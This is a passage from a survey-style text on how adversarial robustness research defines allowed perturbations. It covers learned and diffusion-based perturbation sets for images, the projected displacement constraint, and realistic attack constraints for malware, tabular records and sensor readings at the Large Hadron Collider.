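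Both properties concern how well the set covers the changes in the data. Neither requires every image in the set to be valid, and Wong and Kolter explain why good training doesn't ensure this either. Suppose the decoder's error is zero for almost every code but has a spike of height a and width 2/a². The average error is then less than 1/a. With a = 100, the average is below 0.01 but the worst error is 100. Training minimises only the average, so it can leave a spike that an attack may find.

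#### Choosing the radius

Wong and Kolter tried this on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of simulated corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the attacker is limited to each of three radii, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes for the real pairs.

| Training | Unaltered | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
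| Ordinary | 95.2 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 89.7 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on the learned set barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, unlike most adversarial training. This model also did best under attack, but that result is less impressive because the same generator produced both its training images and the attacks. A more independent test used three corruptions absent from the training data. The model classified 89.9% of those images correctly, compared with 68.1% for the ordinary model and 85.0% for the one trained directly on corrupted images. However, this test measures average performance, because no attacker chose the images.

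A larger radius covers more realistic changes but may also admit invalid ones. A radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow, but keeps motion blur and JPEG compression. Wong and Kolter needed a radius of 28 to include every pair in their validation data. They acknowledged that this radius also admits changes that were not in the data, some possibly unwanted, but they preferred a set that was too large to one that left out real threats. The attacked images looked reasonable to them, but they did not report having people label them.

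Certification didn't reach that far. At a radius of 3.9 they certified at most 39.4% of images, and at 10.2 they certified none.

The training pairs also limit which changes the set can represent. Software had added the fog to these CIFAR-10 images, so the autoencoder learned to imitate a fog filter. In another experiment, Wong and Kolter used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained models to identify the material at each point in the picture. Training on the photographs themselves gave 27.1% accuracy under the worst lighting, and adversarial training on the learned set raised this to 35.4%.

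### Learning weather without pairs

It is hard to photograph the same street sign from the same spot in sunshine and in a blizzard, so Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, used two separate collections of unpaired images, such as clear ones and snowy ones. An image-translation network learns to change the conditions in a picture while keeping its content. The result is a function G(x, δ), where x is the image and δ is typically two to eight numbers, each from −1 to 1, that control how the conditions look.

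The classifier then trains on the usual worst-case loss, with G(x, δ) as the altered image and the maximum taken over δ. Setting G(x, δ) = x + δ gives the pixel-norm version. Robey and colleagues tried searching for the worst δ by gradient, training on the worst of several random values, and training on all the random values. The two random methods usually worked better than the gradient search, as they had for rotation.

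In one test, G learned from clear street signs and signs in light snow. The classifier then scored 70.7% on the heaviest snow in the dataset, compared with 60.9% for an ordinary classifier that had also trained on labelled images of light snow. The set therefore helped with heavier snow than G had learned from. On ImageNet fog the method scored 24.6%, above ordinary training (8.7%) but below an existing method that mixes standard image distortions (29.1%). As with Wong and Kolter's unseen corruptions, nobody chose the test images to fool the classifier, so these results support using the method for bad weather more than for security.

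Robey and colleagues also showed that the classifier's robustness depends heavily on the generator G. They saved copies of G at different stages of training and used each to train a classifier. The copy from step 10 produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did no better than an ordinary one. By step 4,000, G preserved the content of the images, and the resulting classifier was much more robust. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned G will reflect real conditions accurately.

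A mistake in G becomes part of the constraint, because every image that G produces keeps the original's label. If some δ turns a 5 into a smear, the classifier is trained to label the smear a 5. A search for the highest loss may favour such images, and a longer search may find more of them. This could explain why, on house numbers, the classifier trained with one gradient step per image scored 81.9%, but those trained with five or more scored between 75.6% and 79.9%. Robey and colleagues suggest instead that the longer searches found more challenging variation. We can't tell from the accuracies alone which explanation is right.

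### Searching a generator for failures

An attacker with a good enough image generator doesn't need an original photograph. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searched three kinds of generator for images that make a classifier fail. For a diffusion model, the search starts from a random latent code and a written prompt that names the class. It makes several slightly altered copies of the code, generates their images, and scores each image by

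(the classifier's confidence in the expected class) − (its highest confidence in any other class).

A negative score means the classifier has made a mistake, and the search stops. Otherwise, the search keeps the codes with the lowest scores, splices pairs of them together and adds more random noise. If the best score hasn't improved, it doubles the size of the noise.

The only limit on the code is that each number must stay within the range seen during the generator's training, so there is no limit on distance from an original image. The expected label comes from the prompt, so it is right only if the generated image matches the prompt. Raising a setting called the guidance scale makes the generator follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, so choosing its value again means trading validity against coverage.

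Maryam and colleagues sort the resulting failures into three groups: valid images that keep their label, valid images that now belong to another class, and images that don't belong to the task. Only the first group shows a fault in the classifier. Using 364 human assessors, they found that simple generators were good enough for MNIST, while diffusion models produced more usable failures on complex photographs.

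This sorting matters more for better classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier human study which found that failures generated for a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than those for a poor one. This matches what happened with the best CIFAR-10 models under pixel-norm attacks. Automatic checks can't reliably remove the invalid images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) notes that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can rate photographs of house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 images.

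#### Diffusion attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly steer a diffusion model while it generates the image. Such a model starts with noise and removes a little at each step. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), the attack uses the target classifier's gradient after each step to push the image slightly towards the wrong label, then blends the result with an equally noisy version of a reference image. The strength of the blend takes the place of a budget. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on human raters, describes another attack, DA, which changes the latent code but uses the model's attention maps to preserve the image's structure. These maps record which parts of the image relate to one another and to the words of the prompt.

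Both attacks can change shape, texture and colour together, so they cover a much wider range of changes than a single named transformation does. But their perturbation sets are hard to specify. Each set is whatever a particular generator produces under particular settings, so replacing the generator changes the set.

This work also shows the trade-off between coverage and validity. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses a parameter, ε, to control how closely the attack must keep to the intended meaning. Raising ε from 1.5 to 3 loosened this constraint and produced more successful attacks, but at 3 the top of a castle was blurred. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack success as conflicting goals and optimises them in separate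 stages.

Much of the recent interest is in attacks that also work on models the attacker can't inspect. *IDATA* (2026) gives this as a reason to abandon pixel limits. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) reports better transfer between models for laser scans of streets, and larger changes in geometry than norm-limited attacks make. Because the content of a laser scan is its geometry, larger changes give more reason to check that the labels are still correct.

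Attackers don't always make larger changes when there is no pixel limit. In 2021, Chen and colleagues ran an ImageNet contest in which about a hundred teams could alter photographs however they liked, as long as human judges thought each image kept its meaning and quality. The winners added ordinary L-infinity noise, trying budgets from 4 to 64 brightness levels and choosing the smallest that seemed likely to work. The judges saw the original beside each altered image, which favoured small changes.

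*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) describes attacks that may change a subject's pose, background and viewpoint as long as people can still recognise the subject. It compares its method with NatADiff, which steers a diffusion model towards images that share features of the original class and the target class. NatADiff's original version does not explicitly require the subject to be preserved. Images that combine features of both classes are effective at confusing classifiers, but their correct labels are also the most open to dispute.

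## Can the constraint be derived from what would change the correct label?

Researchers who list realistic changes, or learn them from examples, have to check afterwards whether each altered image keeps its label. Another approach starts from the label and restricts a change only to the extent that it moves the image towards another class. Blur or noise could then change the pixels a lot, as long as it didn't turn a dog into a cat.

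The most developed version is the projected displacement threat model from *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025). It scores each perturbation by its size, its direction and the image it starts from, whereas an Lp norm depends only on size.

### Safe and unsafe directions

An image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its pixel values, and a perturbation δ is a step away from that point. A direction u is unsafe for an image x if moving far enough along it reaches an image of another class, and safe otherwise.

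Some unsafe directions reach another class sooner than others. The normalisation function, g*(x, u), is the distance one can travel from x along u before the correct label changes. The exact threat score is then

d*(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g*(x, u) ].

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the step δ moves the image along u. It is negative when the step moves away from the other class, and the inner maximum replaces negative values with zero. The score is therefore the largest fraction of the distance to a class boundary that the step covers in any unsafe direction.

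Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling is robust at a threshold of 1, meaning that no perturbation with a score of 1 or less changes the correct label. If δ leads to an image of another class, then the direction of δ is unsafe, and the label must have changed somewhere before the end of the step. The step is therefore longer than g*, so its score is above 1. They also prove that any classifier that fails at this threshold misclassifies some input. Robustness at this threshold therefore never conflicts with accuracy, whereas robustness under a norm budget can if the budget is too large.

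Even where the theorem holds, the constraint can forbid harmless changes. Suppose an image lies 5 units to the left of a straight vertical boundary between two classes. A step of 40 units straight up is harmless because it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. But the diagonal direction, up and to the right, is unsafe because it reaches the boundary after about 7.1 units. The upward step covers 28.3 units in that direction, so it scores at least 4 and the constraint forbids it. In the terms used for realistic transformations, the exact version of the constraint has perfect validity but incomplete coverage.

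The exact version is also circular. Computing g* requires the correct label of every image along every unsafe direction, and anyone who could supply those labels would already have the perfect classifier that the defended model is meant to approximate. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same circularity in distances that always match human judgments of class.

### Using training images instead

The practical version replaces the perfect labeller with labelled training images. For an image x, each reference image x̃ from another class supplies one unsafe direction, the straight line from x to x̃. The label must change somewhere on that line, but nobody knows where, so Muthukumar and colleagues assume that it changes after a fixed fraction β of the distance. The score becomes

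d(x, δ) = max over reference images x̃ of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β × ‖x̃ − x‖₂) ],

where u is the direction from x to x̃. They set β to 1/2. With a β of 1, a step would score 1 only on arriving at the reference image, well after the label had changed.

For example, if the original is at (0, 0) and the only reference image is at (10, 0), then with β = 1/2 the assumed boundary is 5 units from the original.

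- A step of 4 towards the reference scores 4/5, or 0.8, so a threshold of 1 allows it.
- A step of 6 in the same direction scores 1.2, so the threshold forbids it.
- A step of 40 at right angles scores 0, although its L2 size is ten times that of the first step.

An L2 budget of 40 would let the attacker go all the way to the reference image and beyond.

The score of zero depends on there being only one reference. With a second reference at (10, 40), the same step of 40 ends 10 units from it and scores 1.88. A perturbation can therefore count as harmless only because no reference image lies in that direction.

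For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues used 50 reference images from each of the 1,000 classes, so each image has 49,950 unsafe directions. They chose the references greedily, repeatedly adding the image least similar to those already picked. They needed at least 20 per class for every pair of training images from different classes to score above 1, and 50 was the most their computers could handle.

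Two properties that LPIPS and DreamSim lack make the resulting set easier to search. The score doubles when the perturbation doubles, so an attacker who exceeds the limit can scale the perturbation down. The set is also convex, so a simple iterative method can find the nearest allowed perturbation.

### What the constraint allows on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues scored 30 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths, on 5,000 photographs. For comparison, they also scored the change that turns one photograph into another of a different class. They set the thresholds between low and high threat at about half the average score for such a replacement, which gave 1 for projected displacement, 0.5 for L-infinity and 0.25 for DreamSim.

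The table gives some of their scores for a photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at full strength.

| Change | L-infinity | DreamSim | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Threshold* | *0.5* | *0.25* | *1* |
| Photograph of another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
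| Fog | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

L-infinity hardly distinguishes heavy noise from a different photograph. Projected displacement separates them clearly and allows noise that DreamSim would forbid. Across the whole experiment, both projected displacement and DreamSim could exclude the average replacement photograph while allowing most of the corruptions.

Projected displacement did worse on changes that shift all of a picture's pixel values in the same direction. It forbids the brightened lionfish, which both other measures allow. This is probably because brightening every pixel moves a picture towards every brighter photograph in the reference set, whereas the increases and decreases from noise mostly cancel out.

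Weather had the highest scores. Fog, frost and snow averaged 0.89 at the mildest strength, 1.53 at the next and 2.30 at the harshest, which is higher than the average of about 2 for replacing the picture altogether. Muthukumar and colleagues argue that severe weather effects remove most of the useful information from an image. But a constraint that excludes all but the lightest snow would be little help to someone who wants a street-sign classifier to work in snow.

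These results also come from a fairly easy test. Each comparison uses averages, and no attacker chose the corruptions. The label-changing examples were whole photographs of other classes, which the score is designed to detect. The researchers relied on their own inspection to claim that people can still recognise the heavily blurred and noisy images.

The method has some advantages over DreamSim. It needs no pretrained network or human similarity judgements, so it could work on data that people find hard to compare. It can also identify the training image responsible for a high score. Its score is harder to distort with a tiny perturbation. If the nearest reference is 100 units away, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 can change the score by at most 0.01, whereas a perturbation that small can make DreamSim's score badly wrong.

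Two variants use extra information about the task. One counts only changes to the main object, so damage to the background scores zero. The other raises the score for moves towards similar classes, so a model is penalised less for confusing an English foxhound with an Irish wolfhound than with a fire engine. This second variant relies partly on DreamSim to decide which classes are similar, which makes it less independent of neural metrics than the original method.

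### Leaderboard models under the new constraint

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and then moved each perturbation into the projected displacement set. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Model | L-infinity only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
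| ConvNeXt-L | 25 | 32 |
| Swin-B | 12 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9 | 19 |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5 | 13 |
| XCiT-L12 | 4 | 17 |

The two variants gave scores within one percentage point of these. Muthukumar and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the constraint removes unsafe perturbations. But adding a second limit can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations, and shrinking it can never lower a model's true robust accuracy. Accuracy would have risen in much the same way if the excluded images had all been harmless.

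AutoAttack was also not designed for the new set. It looked for errors within the L-infinity limit, and moving its results into the new set afterwards may have made some successful attacks fail. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for the set would often give lower accuracies, and invite others to develop one.

The paper also defines this test with the same number for both limits, so the projected displacement limit was 16/255, or about 0.063, instead of the theorem's 1. A limit of 1 would have changed almost nothing. For example, if a reference image differs from the original by 0.3 at every pixel value, the assumed boundary is 0.15 away at each value, and an attacker who can change each value by only 0.063 gets at most 42% of the way there. The table is therefore very weak evidence about robustness to the large blurs and heavy noise that the constraint was supposed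 to include.

### The link to nearest-neighbour classification

With β at 1/2 and a threshold of 1, the rule allows an altered image if it is at least as close in L2 distance to its original as to any reference image of another class.

Constraints like this predate projected displacement. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) replaced the norm ball around each training image with the region of images closer to it than to any other training image, so nobody has to choose a budget. They argued that norm balls around the training images cover a vanishingly small part of the space near real data. In one constructed case, training on norm balls needs exponentially more examples than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the closest training image. Their method improved on the best MNIST results at the time and was competitive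 on CIFAR-10.

Kim, Parviainen and Malde used similar regions to measure robustness in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020), but added a distance limit. They proved that the nearest-neighbour classifier is the most robust one possible on the training data once the limit is large enough to have no effect. They concluded that their method measures agreement with that classifier.

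The same reasoning applies to projected displacement if every training image serves as a reference. Leaving ties aside, an allowed image is then closer to its original than to any training image of another class, so its nearest training image has the original's label. Every image is also in the allowed set of its nearest training image. A model that is perfectly robust on the training data would therefore have to agree with the nearest-neighbour classifier on every image.

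A standard based on L2 distance is poor for photographs, because L2 distance is unreliable in the same ways that led researchers to look for an alternative. The practical version therefore replaces the perfect labeller with a poor one.

Using only 50 references per class weakens this link but creates another problem. The score grows in proportion to the step, so an even blend of two photographs scores half as much as replacing one with the other. Replacements score about 2 on average, so for many pairs the blend is probably within the threshold of 1 of both photographs, and no model can give it both labels.

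### Label changes that the directions miss

A perturbation's score can't exceed its L2 length divided by half the distance to the nearest reference. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, an L2 change of only 19. To forbid this change at a threshold of 1, the reference set would need a photograph of another class within 38 units of the goldfinch image. At 224 by 224 pixels, two photographs that close would typically differ by less than 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, in each color value. Unrelated photographs are rarely that similar, so the constraint would probably allow the pineapple and still require the label "goldfinch".

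Many different changes to an image may change its correct label. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations found with adversarially trained networks can strongly and precisely change the category people see, starting from arbitrary images. Perturbations found with ordinary networks did not have this effect. These results make it unlikely that straight lines to 50 photographs per class capture most of the ways a label can change, though they don't establish that every image has such a perturbation nearby.

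The score also isn't designed to recognise images that show no class at all, as Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found were of this kind.

Muthukumar and colleagues call their choices of β and reference images heuristic and leave better ways of choosing references to future work. They say the score should not replace perceptual metrics because it is not meant to rank two harmless changes, so they consider human tests of perceived similarity out of scope. Leaving out those tests is reasonable, but the method's central claim is about labels, and asking people to label images from the allowed set would test that claim directly.

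No later work appears to have used or criticised the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still defines adversarial examples using a norm ball, though it warns that the ball is not a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

### Labels and attackers

Even a perfect version of this constraint would not account for the attacker's goals and abilities. If a filter's only classes are "explicit" and "harmless", replacing the person in an intimate picture keeps the label but makes the picture useless for harassing that person. The constraint may also allow changes that an attacker can't make. For example, a person with a few stickers can't blur a whole road sign. And like an Lp norm, the constraint doesn't apply to a spammer who starts from scratch, because there is no original to compare the result with.

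## What constraints apply to malware, network traffic and tabular records?

Malware detectors scan most programs without anyone looking at them, and a bank's fraud model usually scores a payment before any employee sees it, so an attacker doesn't need the altered input to resemble the original. According to Gilmer and colleagues, a malware author's altered program has to run and still do its damage. An altered payment has to be one that could really occur.

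The correct label for a program depends on what it does, so a version that still steals passwords is still malware, however different its code. Researchers therefore don't need a measure of resemblance here, unlike with images, but they need to know which edits keep a program working and which tabular records are possible.

### Editing programs instead of features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) set out a framework that malware researchers still use, for instance in *REPLICANT* (2026). The framework separates the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model computes from them. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into its features, x = φ(z). For example, the Android malware detector Drebin represents an app as a long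 list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app has a particular property, such as requesting a given permission or containing a given web address.

An attacker who has worked out which pixel values would fool an image classifier can simply save them as a picture. There is usually no such route from a list of features back to a program. The attacker has to edit the program and see which features result, under four kinds of constraint:

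- **Available transformations** are the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object must still do what the attacker needs.
- **Plausibility** means that the object must seem genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the edits must survive any automatic clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

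Human judgement returns with plausibility, if an analyst opens the file. Pierazzi and colleagues note that this constraint is hard to check automatically.

A real edit also changes features that the attacker didn't mean to change. Adding one function call may require extra code to supply its inputs, and that code has features of its own. If T is the sequence of edits and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the result is

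φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. They can make the program look more or less malicious, and the same addition can have different side effects in two different programs.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) measured how large these side effects can be. They repaired and reran the method that Pierazzi and colleagues had used to test their own framework. The method changed an average of about 21 features per app against one detector and about 27 against another, but it altered more than 900 of the app's components.

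Distance in feature space is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues tested a hardened version of Drebin that forces an attacker to change more features. Apps that evaded it had more changed features than apps that evaded the ordinary version, but the two groups differed little on general measures such as size, so counting features had overstated the benefit of the defence.

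A detector can fail a test on its features and still be safe from real programs, because the features that fool it may describe a program that can't exist, such as the earlier one that would have to make 12.3 function calls. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that such a detector might even catch every working variant of a malicious program, in which case no attack can succeed. But Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a program can fool a detector only if some allowed change to its features would, so a detector that passes the test by resisting every allowed feature change is safe.

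### Checking that the program still works

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count a program's semantics as preserved if the modified program gives the same results as the original on a set of tests, so the strictness of the constraint depends on the tests.

Earlier researchers often checked only that an altered app installed and started. Scano and colleagues also looked for errors while the app ran, and then checked whether it made the same calls to the Android system as the original. The table gives their results for three earlier methods.

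| Method | Installed | Ran without errors | Behaved as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

(Scano and colleagues' text gives the last figure as 38, not 32.) The third method's additions broke every app until Scano and colleagues fixed a second fault, even though the method only adds code that never runs and so should have preserved behaviour by design.

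An evaluator who counts broken apps as successful attacks will underestimate the detector. AdvDroidZero's best success rate against Drebin on one dataset was 84%, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% of its attempts both evaded the detector and preserved the app's behaviour. Their test runs each app for four minutes, so it can miss behaviour that starts later, and the monitoring software failed to record all the calls for two apps. They describe preserving semantics as far from solved.

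### Records that cannot exist

Tabular data, such as loan applications and summaries of network connections, comes in rows with named fields. *FraudBench* (2026) lists typical rules for financial records: amounts must be positive, categories must be valid, and some loan fields must be arithmetically consistent with each other.

Suppose a record of a network connection gives the bytes sent, the bytes received and the total. A simple detector computes 2 × sent − total and flags the connection if the result is above zero.

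| Change | Sent | Received | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Raise the total only | 600 | 400 | 1,250 | −50 |
| Send 250 more bytes | 850 | 400 | 1,250 | 450 |
| Receive 250 more bytes | 600 | 650 | 1,250 | −50 |

An ordinary gradient attack would raise the total, because that lowers the score. But 600 and 400 don't add up to 1,250, so no connection could produce the second row, and a one-line check would reject it. Sending more data produces a possible record but raises the score. Receiving more data works, but only if the attacker controls what the other computer sends. An attacker who controls only the sending side would have to send at most 400 bytes, which may be too few for the job. A record can therefore pass the arithmetic check even if this attacker can't produce it.

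The three fields define a three-dimensional space, and the possible records lie on a plane within it. Reducing the perturbation budget doesn't help, because almost all points in a norm ball are off that plane, however small the ball is.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) measures how badly a record breaks such rules by squaring the error in each rule and adding the results. Its credit-scoring data has six rules that relate fields to one another. The example above has one rule. The second row breaks it by 250, so its violation is 250², or 62,500, while the other rows score zero.

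Attacks designed for images can break even the simplest rules of tabular data. A table usually stores a category as a series of zeros with a single 1, so the values sum to 1. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained image attack produced values as high as 247,739 in such a field.

Many researchers still enforce only some of the constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which fields an attacker can change, 28 considered relations between fields, and only 13 considered both of these and the structure of the data.

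### Learning the rules from data

Writing out every rule takes an expert, so *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns the rules from real records. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any that a real record breaks. In the paper's example, it would learn that the remote-login service SSH runs only over the TCP protocol and the clock-setting service NTP only over UDP.

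The most specific rules that can be learned from a dataset accept only the records already in it, which would leave an attacker with almost no options. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the most general rules, which give the attacker the most freedom. They learned 5,330 rules from a dataset of network connections and 1,995 from a dataset of phishing websites.

Up to 82% of the examples from projected gradient descent broke at least one rule. Sheatsley and colleagues then used a solver to repair these examples by changing a few more fields. This raised model accuracy by up to 34%, because many repaired examples no longer fooled the model.

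That figure probably overstates the protection. Sheatsley and colleagues counted an example as correctly classified if the solver couldn't repair it, which happened with about 40% of the gradient attack's examples on the phishing data. They also built an attack that changes one field at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the solver could repair nearly all of them. Some of the apparent robustness therefore came from the gradient attack being poorly suited to the constraint.

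Learned rules can also forbid records that do occur. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected 1.7% of the real network records in the test set and 0.45% of the phishing ones. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of fields, so the team had to cut the network data from 41 fields to 11.

### Can cheap attacks train a model to resist realistic ones?

Realistic attacks are slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that editing one Windows program and testing that it still worked took about 45 seconds, while projected gradient descent altered a list of features in 0.002 seconds. If training against the faster attack also protected against the realistic one, defenders would not need an exact constraint during training.

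Dyrmishi and colleagues tried this in three domains. For text, the low-compute attack misspelt words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the realistic attack changed traffic features without breaking the rules that connect them. The table shows the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

| Task | No attacks in training | Cheap attacks | Realistic attacks |
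|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Text: news topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Adversarial training on examples that take little compute to generate gave full protection for botnet detection, some for text and almost none for malware detection. Raising the number of these malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change the result.

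Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the two attacks are. They measured whether the attacks moved an input in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The botnet attacks scored 0.88 to 0.97, but the malware attacks scored only 0.39. In the botnet dataset the team examined, both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent through a particular port.

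The botnet result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team knew of no attack that edits real botnet traffic, so their realistic attack also modified features and used gradients, much like the one that needs less compute. The test shows that protection carries over between two similar attacks. One of the three detectors was also poor to begin with, scoring 63.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50.

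Another attack in the malware experiment was constrained by a set of rules about features. All of its examples satisfied those rules, but training on them gave 75.75%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. A list of features can satisfy every known rule and still be unlike any that editing a real program would produce.

### Limiting cost instead of distance

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attacks on tabular data should be limited mainly by the money or effort they take. They ask whether changing a $200 payment to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Neither question has a clear answer, and a fraudster would care about how much money or effort the change takes rather than whether it is imperceptible.

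Their first constraint allows any possible record x′ for which

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning record x into x′ and ε is now a budget in, say, dollars. Unlike a norm, c can handle categories, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. Researchers had used such costs before adversarial images became popular, then largely dropped them in favour of distances.

The second constraint includes what the attacker stands to gain, g. It allows an attack only if

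g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. Suppose it costs $50 to get a payment past the detector and the attacker wants to make at least $100. A $120 fraud isn't worth attempting, but a $2,000 fraud is. If the attack doesn't change the gain, this amounts to giving each record its own budget, here $20 for the first payment and $1,900 for the second. Kireev and colleagues found that a defence with the same budget for every record can make a model less robust against attackers who seek profit.

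The defender doesn't have to know the exact costs. A model that resists every attack costing up to $50 by the defender's estimates also resists an attacker with $50 for whom the same changes cost more. But if the estimates are too low, the model has to resist changes that no attacker could afford, which may reduce its accuracy on unmodified inputs.

Kireev and colleagues deliberately don't require the correct label to stay the same, since any affordable attack that achieves its goal is a threat. This makes sense for fraud, because using a different phone doesn't make a thief's purchase legitimate. It works less well for loans. An applicant who pays off a debt to get past the model may have become more likely to repay, which would make approval correct.

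The method also does not handle linked fields, because the team chose fields that an attacker could change independently. Exact attacks were too slow for training, so the team trained on a larger set that includes impossible records, such as a payment from a device that is half Android and half iPhone. The resulting defences still worked in their experiments, but the malware result above shows that such a shortcut can fail elsewhere.

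### Sensor noise at the Large Hadron Collider

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no attacker. CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. To find the correct angle for a crystal, operators rotate it while two sensors record lost particles, and a neural network classifies short windows of the readings. Fink and colleagues wanted to know whether the worst plausible noise could make the network miss the correct angle.

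Some noise comes from the particle beam and affects both sensors together, while some comes from each sensor's electronics. Fink and colleagues therefore wrote the perturbation at time t on sensor c as

δ(t, c) = 0.10 × u(t) + 0.02 × v(t, c),

in units of that sensor's normal variation, with u and v anywhere between −1 and 1. Both sensors share u, but each has its own v. The team chose the two budgets by examining noise in real recordings.

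Before the network receives each window, the software also subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation, and fills any unused space with zeros. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 become −1, 0 and 1. An attack on the network's input might change the 0 to 0.1, but no readings could produce −1, 0.1 and 1, because processed values always sum to zero. Changing one number without adjusting the others therefore produces an impossible input, as it does with the bytes in the network record.

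The table gives the robust accuracy that the attack software reported and the robust accuracy after Fink and colleagues ran each altered input through the real processing steps.

| Attack | Reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic noise, real processing | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Simple noise limit, real processing | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Simple noise limit, processing ignored | 9.5% | 76.7% |

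An evaluator who used the simple limit and ignored the processing would have reported 9.5% instead of 79.4% for the same network, a difference of about 70 percentage points. About 57 of those points came from ignoring the processing, and the remaining 12 or so came from letting the noise on the two sensors vary independently. The check covered the size of the noise and the unused space but apparently not whether the sensors shared the noise, which would explain why the second row didn't rise to 79.4%.

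Adversarial training with the realistic noise raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%. Accuracy on unaltered readings also rose slightly, from 93.9% to 94.3%, whereas adversarially trained image models usually lose accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why there is no complete list of safe edits

The problem is closer to being solved for sensor readings and tabular records than for images. A computer can check whether a record's fields add up, and engineers can measure sensor noise, but no formula can reliably determine whether a picture still shows a dog. The remaining work for records is mostly to find all the rules and to learn what attackers can change and how much money or effort each change takes. This requires expert knowledge but not a perfect classifier.

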